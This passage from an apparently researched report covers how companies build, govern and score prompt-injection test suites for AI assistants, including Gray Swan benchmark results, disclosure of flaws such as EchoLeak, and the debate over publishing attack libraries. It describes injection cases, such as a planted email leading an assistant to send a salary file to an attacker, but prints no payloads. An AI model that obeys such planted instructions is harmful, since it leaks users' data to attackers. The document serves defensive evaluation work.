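On the same 230 cases, attacks succeeded against A about twice as often as against B. The headline rates were equal because the suite became harder by about as much as the assistant improved. Dropping the 50 easy cases raises the attack success rate against A from 20.0% to 25.3% without any change to A, and adding the 80 hard ones raises it to 39.1%. Replacing A with B brings the rate back to 20.0%.

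If the cases were independent, the margin of error on the 19-point difference would be about eight points. Real cases share goals and techniques, so the true margin is probably wider, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference.

Without the backfill, the team could have used the anchor cases to show the direction of the change, since B did much better on them. They couldn't have shown its size on version 2 as a whole, because that requires a guess about how A would do on the 80 new cases. If A's disadvantage were the same number of percentage points on the new cases as on the anchors, attacks would succeed against A in about 48 of the 80. If the ratio of the odds were the same, the figure would be 59. If the ratio of the rates were the same, it would be 108, which is impossible with only 80 cases. The real figure is 52, so the first guess is closest, but the team couldn't have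 known that in advance.

### Freezing, backfilling and anchor cases

The methods need different numbers of extra runs and fail in different ways. The table counts the extra runs in the worked example, with one attempt per case. These counts hold only if the harness, environments and success checks for the anchor cases haven't changed. If they have, the stored results no longer apply and the team has to run the whole version.

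| Method | Extra runs | Main ways it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: run B on version 1 | 50 (the dropped cases) | The old attacks leak or go stale, and the old environment stops working |
| Backfill: run A on version 2 | 80 (the new cases) | A is no longer available, or the rebuilt A differs from the original |
| Anchor cases: compare A and B on the shared 150 | None | The anchors leak, go stale or change unnoticed, or represent the rest of the suite badly |

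Freezing a test suite is the simplest approach to explain, and it works well for a few months. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, is a careful example. Each release has a manifest that fixes the tasks, websites, code and machine images. The maintainers make corrections in a new release and leave the old one untouched. They advise users to compare results only within one release.

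But a manifest can't freeze outside software or web content, so the 12 Terminal-Bench tasks that broke when these changed would have broken in a frozen copy too. The larger problem for an injection suite is that its attacks get older. Version 1's attacks succeeded against B in at least 12 of 200 cases, or 6% if the attacks in the 50 dropped cases all failed. A company that froze version 1 would then report that the attack success rate fell from 20% to about 6%, without finding out that the new attacks succeed 42.5% of the time.

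Replacing the whole suite avoids old attacks but means scores can't be compared directly across versions. *OS-Omni* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, plans to release its tasks in waves of 300, each harder than the last, and to tie every result to its wave. Comparisons within a wave will be fair. But measuring progress between waves will require running older agents on the new tasks, because a lower score on a harder wave doesn't show that agents got worse.

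Backfilling gives the most direct comparison, since both systems face the current attacks. The cost grows with the number of systems to compare and the number of attempts per case. At 100 attempts per case, the 80 extra runs become 8,000 for each old system. The old system's model, system prompt, tools and filter must also all still be available, so backfilling is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

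A backfill can also be biased if the testers found all 80 new attacks by trying them on only one of the two systems, so the team should record which system the testers used to find each attack.

Anchor cases take almost no extra work, so it is easy to trust them too much. They are also the oldest cases in the suite and have had the longest time to leak. If attacks had succeeded against A in 35 of the new cases instead of 52, A and B would be almost equal on those cases, at 43.8% and 42.5%, but B would still do far better on the anchors. The likely explanation would be that B's model had trained on the anchors, or that engineers had tuned its filter on them. The overall attack success rate on version 2 would still be much lower for B, at 20.0% against 31.7% for A. A team should therefore report anchor cases and new cases separately, even after a full backfill.

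If only one of the 150 anchor attacks succeeds against each system, the anchors are too stale to show which system is better. The team has to choose anchors of varied difficulty and replace only some of them in each version, so that consecutive versions share enough cases for comparison. Withholding some anchors from the applied AI team also helps.

An anchor can also change while keeping its identifier. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents this in τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Between releases 0.2.0 and 1.0.0, its maintainers changed some tasks and the scoring of many retail ones but kept the same identifiers. In 40 retail tasks, a language model now judges requirements that the older release didn't apply. Anyone matching tasks by identifier would still treat these as anchors. Comparing hashes of the whole case, including its success check, would catch the change.

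Some changes are harmless, so a different hash is a reason to check what changed before discarding a comparison. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a practical test on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose maintainers had revised many tasks. Of the 80 original tasks it used, 71 are also in the revised release. For 68 of those 71, the original reference solution got the same verdict under the old and new tests. The other three could not serve as anchors without further investigation. Tests that agree on a correct solution may still disagree on a wrong one. For the email suite, the team could rescore last year's stored transcripts with the new check, which would cover both real successes and real failures.

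The company can combine methods. On the day it changes the suite, it should run the assistant it currently ships on both the old and new versions. This takes one extra run, while the model is certain to be available, and separates the effect of the new suite from that of the next product change. The company should also keep the anchors in every version as a check that takes little effort. Freezing the suite works for a short project, such as choosing between three filters this month, when stability matters more than fresh attacks.

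### Claude Opus 4.8 on a newer benchmark

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. When Opus 4.8 came out in May, its published injection result was about 9.6% on Gray Swan's older ART benchmark. By July, Anthropic had replaced ART with Gray Swan's newer benchmark of indirect injections. On the newer benchmark, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. Both models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

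Anthropic published results for both models on the newer benchmark, where the older model's rate is a little under three times the new model's. If it had published only the new model's result, readers would have had to compare 9.6% on the older benchmark with 2.0% on the newer one, and some would have called that a fivefold improvement. The newer benchmark's attacks came from a contest in the first quarter of 2026, before either model was released, so presumably neither was a target and the selection of attacks doesn't favour either model in that way.

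The card doesn't state when Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark. Its coding and browser results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards match those in the June card for Sonnet 5 to the last digit, so Anthropic evidently reused stored results for those tests. Reusing results saves money and is sensible if the attacks, harness and success checks haven't changed. A comparability version beside each test would let readers confirm that they haven't.

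The difference on the newer benchmark is also small in absolute terms. A gap of 3.5 points across 28 scenarios is about one scenario. If the harness had tried each of the benchmark's 1,130 attacks once, the one-attempt rates would mean about six successes against Opus 4.8 and two against Opus 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The adaptive tests give better evidence that Opus 5 is harder to attack. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell from 23 to 13 of 40 in coding, from 7 to 1 of 14 in computer use, and from 81 to 11 of 129 in the browser. The coding result needs some caution because Anthropic doesn't name the models it optimised that attacker on, which may have included Opus 4.8. The fall in the browser test is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

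When Anthropic replaces the newer benchmark in its turn, someone will have to run Opus 5 on the replacement too.

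## Who owns a shared suite, who may see it, and who decides

Suppose the engineer who corrected the success check to count pasted files works on the applied AI team, and her next correction lowers the attack success rate instead of raising it. Attacks succeed in 8 of 40 cases, but in 3 of those 8 the assistant drafted the email to the attacker and never sent it. She argues that an unsent draft does no harm, so she changes the check, and the rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. She may well be right, but the company has let the team it is scoring change how successful attacks are counted.

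### Four separate rights

Control of a suite consists of four rights, which a company can give to different people: to read the cases, to change them, to run them without reading them, and to act on the result. *How Salesforce Builds Reproducible Red Teaming Infrastructure* recommends giving many teams access to test data but letting few edit it, so that anyone can repeat a test without corrupting it. That is good advice for regression tests, but held-out cases need tighter limits because reading them is enough to spoil them.

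The invented company could divide its cases into three sets and assign the rights as follows.

| Set | Who reads | Who changes | Who runs | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open regression set (repaired faults) | Both teams | Either team proposes, the other approves | Anyone, after every change | The build system blocks a change that fails a severe case |
| Restricted set (unfixed faults) | The security team and the engineers doing the repair | The security team | The same people who read it | The head of security sets a deadline, and the head of product can accept the risk in writing |
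| Held-out set (measurement) | A separate evaluation group | The evaluation group | The evaluation group, on request | The head of product, before each release |

The evaluation group might be two people who report to neither team. A company too small for that could pay an outside tester to keep the test cases.

If the evaluation group sends its planted emails through the applied AI team's test server, the payloads end up in that server's logs, where any engineer can read them. To keep the cases private, the group needs its own copy of the assistant, with logs that the applied AI team can't open.

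Gray Swan's contest for indirect injections shows how an outside organisation divides the same rights. Dziemian and colleagues published the full evaluation kit without the attack strings, so anyone can test their own attacks in the contest's scenarios. They also run the complete benchmark for others on request. The drawback is that those others can't investigate a puzzling result if they can't see the transcripts, as happened to Anthropic with Gray Swan's older benchmark.

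The right to change a suite includes the right to design it. Dziemian and colleagues wrote the contest's scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and contestants then attacked models from all four companies. The labs know what their agents do, so their help probably made the scenarios more realistic. It could also have steered the scenarios away from known weaknesses, even if nobody intended that. Contestants saw random aliases instead of model names, which stopped them from favouring a lab but couldn't correct a bias in the design.

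The security team has a conflict of interest too. If its managers judge it by the number of faults it finds, it gains from a success check that counts drafts. So neither team should settle the argument about the three drafts. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, an automated judge gave the first verdict and experts from the government institutes heard appeals. At the company, the evaluation group could decide such disputes. Whatever it decides, it should rescore the previous release's transcripts by the same rule, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new definition for an improvement.

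### How a case moves after a fix

The tester's planted message starts in the restricted set because anyone who reads it could use it to steal a file until the fix ships. One named engineer receives the message. The rest of the applied AI team can reduce the risk without seeing it, for example by removing the assistant's permission to write to outside addresses.

When the engineer thinks the repair works, the security team tries rewordings that she hasn't seen. If any of them gets the file out, the case stays restricted. If they all fail, the case can move to the open regression set once no customer is running a version without the repair.

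If a held-out case revealed the fault, somebody has to decide how much to tell the engineer. The evaluation group could first describe only the goal and the technique, and let her write her own payload. If she still needs to read the original, the group stops counting the case in the measured rate, writes a replacement and raises the comparability version. A case should never move back from the open set to the held-out set. If each release exposed three cases, a held-out set of 40 would lose 30% of its original cases in four releases, so writing replacements has to be part of somebody's job.

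This division is a recommendation that combines practices different organisations use separately. CAISI tested its new attacks on held-out user tasks, MLCommons keeps some of its prompts hidden, and Salesforce advises limiting who can edit. None of them is documented as running all three sets.

### How findings reach product teams

Salesforce's undated post describes its review and testing process in unusual detail. Product teams fill in a form about how the product will work and which safeguards it has. Product managers on the Responsible AI & Tech team decide whether the product needs a review, and the review lists the likely harms. A testing team then designs tests with the product team, reports the faults it finds, writes a report for leadership and tests again once the product team has made its changes. Salesforce admits that it sometimes has to improvise its data and that some test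 plans lack detail. The process treats prompt injection as one risk among several. It also lets the product team help design its own test, which is the conflict that a held-out set is meant to avoid.

Microsoft's 2024 technical report on Phi-3, a family of small models, describes a shorter loop in which an independent red team attacked a model, the developers built new training data from the team's findings, and the red team attacked again. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and Google DeepMind reruns its adaptive suite on successive versions of Gemini. NVIDIA develops the garak scanner in public, and Anthropic reports its injection results in system cards.

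These accounts mostly cover how a developer finds attacks and what it does with them. They are much less help with the invented company's questions about which engineers may read an unfixed case, how long they have to fix it, and who can release the product without a fix. For those, a company mostly has to rely on advice and ordinary security practice.

### Passing a case to a supplier

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that security teams use to show how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The right-hand column below is a suggested use for injection suites, not a documented one.

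| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for the email case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The working payload, on the day of the discovery |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The full case, sent to the model's supplier |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | A warning to customers, without the payload |
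| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the technique, for other security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The repaired case, if the company publishes it |

A case marked RED can't go into a shared repository, so the company would have to relabel it before the harness could run it. The labels also restrict who may see a case but not what they may do with it. A supplier could respect AMBER+STRICT and still train its next model on the payload. The company might want that, but the case would then give that supplier an unfair advantage in any comparison with its rivals. The company should state separately whether the supplier may train on the case.

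Before reporting the problem, the security team needs to know who is responsible for each part of it. The model followed the planted instruction, a filter failed to block it, and the company itself gave the assistant permission to write to outside addresses. Each part may have a different supplier. The team can rerun the case, replacing one part at a time, then send each supplier only what it needs to reproduce its share of the problem.

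An embargo is an agreed period during which the finder of a flaw keeps it private while the supplier fixes it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Prompt injections can take longer to fix. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security privately told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Aim Security published the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, about five months later, after Microsoft had fixed it.

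An embargo on a prompt injection should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the finder's reworded payloads also fail. A model supplier can block one wording in a day and leave the weakness in place, so it is harder for the finder and supplier to agree that a fix works than it usually is with ordinary software.

The same payload may also work on models from companies that haven't been told about it. Gray Swan gives each lab that took part in its contest the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gives everything to the UK and US institutes. This only partly prevents a lab from collecting attacks on its rivals' products, because the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on every other model too. Anthropic receives those attacks but OpenAI doesn't, even though they also beat its models. The institutes are the obvious bodies to warn the other companies. CAISI says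 it will use the data to improve its own measurements and to advise on future contests.

### Personal data in cases from incidents

A case built from a real incident can contain a lot of other people's information. In the invented finding, this includes the salary file and the mailbox's messages from customers who don't know the company is testing anything. The payload may include the name of the employee it targeted, and the sending address may belong to an innocent person whose account the attacker took over.

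European data protection law (the GDPR) requires a company to use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The law still applies if the company replaces each name with a code but can still work out who is who. A hash of an email address has the same weakness, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

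Rebuilding a case with invented people is much easier than removing real data from it later. If a customer asks the company to delete her message after it has entered the suite, the team has to remove it from every copy and stored transcript. That changes the hashes and may make old results impossible to reproduce. So the original evidence should stay in the incident file, with a deletion date and few readers, and only the rebuilt case should enter the suite. The team then has to check that the attack still works, since the rebuilt mailbox may lack whatever made the assistant open the message. If the supplier can reproduce the fault only with the real data, the company's lawyers should decide whether to send it.

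### The dispute over publishing attacks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with rewritten payloads in *AutoDojo*, where a filter that had stopped every standard attack let 28% of the rewritten ones through. They released the program that writes the attacks and a library of finished attacks sorted by model and defence. Other organisations that hold strong attacks have made different choices about what to release.

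| Attacks | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo | The attack program and a library of finished payloads | Attackers get them too, and the library starts to go stale on release |
| The US and UK institutes' attacks on AgentDojo | CAISI's improvements to the framework, but not the attacks | Outsiders can't reproduce the 81% success rate |
| Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark (ART) | A ranking on hidden attacks, under the plan in the paper | Outsiders can't look for mistakes in the cases or the grading |
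| Gray Swan's later contest | The scenarios, plus 95 attacks on the open-weight Qwen model | The 95 attacks had all failed against closed models |

One argument for publishing is that it lets researchers build on each other's attacks and check each other's claims. Ma and colleagues started from two earlier attack methods and compared their program with four, giving each the same number of tries. They couldn't have done this if those methods had been kept secret. They also criticise an influential set of attacks on published defences as hard to repeat, because people helped to write many of them. Someone who favours withholding can reply that researchers need the method and the environment more than a list of payloads that work today. That is a fair reply for new research, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to check a particular published result.

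Supporters of publication also say that attackers can find these payloads for themselves. The attacker whom Ma and colleagues assume can post text that an agent will read, count the successes and rent a strong language model. Many criminals could do that, but a library saves them the work, and if it is sorted by defence they can see what to try first. There is also evidence that payloads written for a simulated bank would not need much adaptation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports one template that worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Those models are old and the template was for single messages, but using it takes no skill because an attacker only has to fill in the harmful task.

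Publishing a flaw in ordinary software also pushes suppliers to fix it and helps users learn what to install. This argument for publication is weaker for prompt injections. If David C is right that nobody may ever fully fix them, a published attack may have no patch. Users could still respond by removing an assistant's riskier tools.

The main argument for withholding test cases is that secrecy protects people who use vulnerable products and keeps the test useful for longer. The secrecy is imperfect, because each of the hundreds of people who took part in Gray Swan's later contest knows the attacks they wrote. Withholding also gives the holder a lot of power, since it decides who may run the test and whether a complaint about the grading is justified. Gray Swan sells security testing, and the labs whose models it ranks also sponsor its contests. I don't think that discredits its results,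 but it is a reason for an outsider to inspect the cases. The government institutes' 81% is no easier to check, but it is easier to trust because they have no competing product.

In a cautious compromise, Gray Swan released 95 attacks on Qwen, selected because they had failed against every closed model it tested. If the invented company ran them on an assistant built on one of those closed models, it would probably measure an attack success rate close to zero. The sample is useful for learning the format and for testing open-weight models, but not for measuring the assistant's resistance.

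Delayed publication would be a better compromise. An organisation could publish the goals, environments, success checks and number of cases immediately. It could publish the payloads once it has replaced them and the affected suppliers have had time to respond. The contest now runs often enough to allow this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, and other labs are now sponsoring a Gray Swan bounty for injections against agent software already in production. Attacks from that bounty will need stricter handling than attacks on simulated mailboxes, because they work on products that people are using.

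### Holding a release because of a score

Conley and Chang, writing for Cisco, propose two limits for companies that measure attack success rates before each release. A company would hold a release for review if the success rate rose by more than 3 percentage points in any of six categories: the three kinds of prompt manipulation and the three kinds of content with the highest rates. It would also review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. They offer both limits as practices that organisations could adopt, but give no example of a release held because of them.

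They chose 3 points because the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate, measured on all 2,006 prompts, was 2.11 points. But the rule compares the rates of two releases, and if the two runs are independent, the margin on the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.98 points. The 3-point limit is therefore only just above the margin of error, even with the full set of prompts.

But the rule applies to categories, each of which contains only some of the prompts. If an attack succeeds at a rate p in both releases, the number of prompts n that a category needs for a margin of d on the difference is

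n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ d)².

A category with a 2% success rate needs about 170 prompts per release for a margin of 3 points. It needs about 770 at a 10% rate and about 1,370 at 20%. Conley and Chang's highest-scoring manipulation succeeded 37.5% of the time across all the models, and a category with that rate would need about 2,000 prompts, the size of their entire set.

With fewer prompts, the rule would mostly detect noise. Suppose a category has 100 prompts and a steady success rate of 20%. Two independent runs of an unchanged assistant would show a rise of more than 3 points about 27% of the time. With six such categories, at least one would exceed the limit in about 85% of harmless releases if the categories were independent. They overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Reusing the same prompts removes some of the noise, but if 10 of the 100 changed result between runs, the margin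 of error would still be about 6 points, well above the 3-point limit. Cisco's rules may require no new tools, as the company says, but they would require many more prompts.

However many prompts the suite has, a real rise of exactly 3 points will measure above the limit only about half the time. A rise from 0.5% to 3% stays under the limit, even though attacks succeed six times as often. Because each release is compared with the one before, five rises of 2.9 points could add 14.5 points without triggering a review. Comparing each release with the best earlier one would prevent this.

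The 15-point limit is also flawed because it measures the gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn failure rates, not how high those rates are. A model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would pass. The rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. It also flags GPT-5.2, whose rates were 4.74% single-turn and 23.50% multi-turn. If GPT-5.2's single-turn rate doubled, the gap would shrink to about 14 points and the rule would no longer flag it, even though the model had become easier to attack. A large gap is a good reason to investigate a test, but it shouldn't determine whether a model is released.

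Any published limit also encourages a team to work on whatever is measured against it. Conley and Chang point out that a fix for one kind of manipulation could noticeably lower a model's overall rate. They present this as an efficient way to reduce risk, but it is also an efficient way to pass the test. If the email team knows that its release date depends on three stock techniques, it will defend against those first and may not get to a fourth.

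An average can also hide the result that matters most. In one exercise, CAISI measured five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, which doesn't show how often either of those two attacks succeeded. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. A limit therefore has to specify the goals and the number of attempts as well as the number of points.

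The invented company's 40 held-out cases are too few to support a 3-point limit, since each case is worth 2.5 points and a second success would trigger a review. A rule about particular cases would work better. If an attack with a severe goal failed against the old release but succeeds against the new one, the company holds the new release while someone reads the transcript and repeats the run. The company can consider the held-out rate, with its margin, but shouldn't decide by that rate alone. It should write the rule down before the test. The head of product may still release the assistant, but must sign a written reason and set a date to review the decision.

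### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose models and NIST's guidance all cover adversarial testing, but they apply to different organisations.

| Text | To whom it applies | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resilience to attack, testing before release, and dated and signed test reports | Binding from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
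| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adversarial testing, with records, to find and reduce systemic risks | Binding since August 2025 |
| Code of practice, safety and security chapter | The same model providers, if they sign | Model evaluations, mitigations that withstand attack, and reports to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance |
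| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Any organisation | Adversarial testing as part of measuring risk | Voluntary |

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't supply the thresholds, so a provider has to choose its own and be able to defend them. Conley and Chang cite Article 15 for the duty to test, but that article instead requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses.

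An ordinary email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. A tool that screens job applications usually is, so David C's example of hidden text in a CV would come under these rules. Suppliers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, and the Act presumes a model is in that group from the amount of computing used to train it. Those duties concern large-scale harms, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, so a supplier could meet them without testing whether someone's assistant forwards a salary file.

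For the invented company, the GDPR may matter more than the AI Act. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to have security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether it works. It doesn't mention prompt injection or require a suite. But if an email caused the salary file to leak, a dated record of tests and repairs would be useful evidence that the company had taken the risk seriously. A record of a severe fault that nobody repaired would be evidence that it hadn't, which is another reason for the restricted set to have deadlines.

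NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, though a customer can require it by contract. The guidance is still developing. MeriTalk reported in January 2026 that CAISI was asking industry how it measures and improves the security of AI agents. Later that year, NIST reorganised the consortium of companies and other organisations that helps it with AI measurement. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of the consortium's six groups will write standard templates for documenting AI datasets, models and tests.
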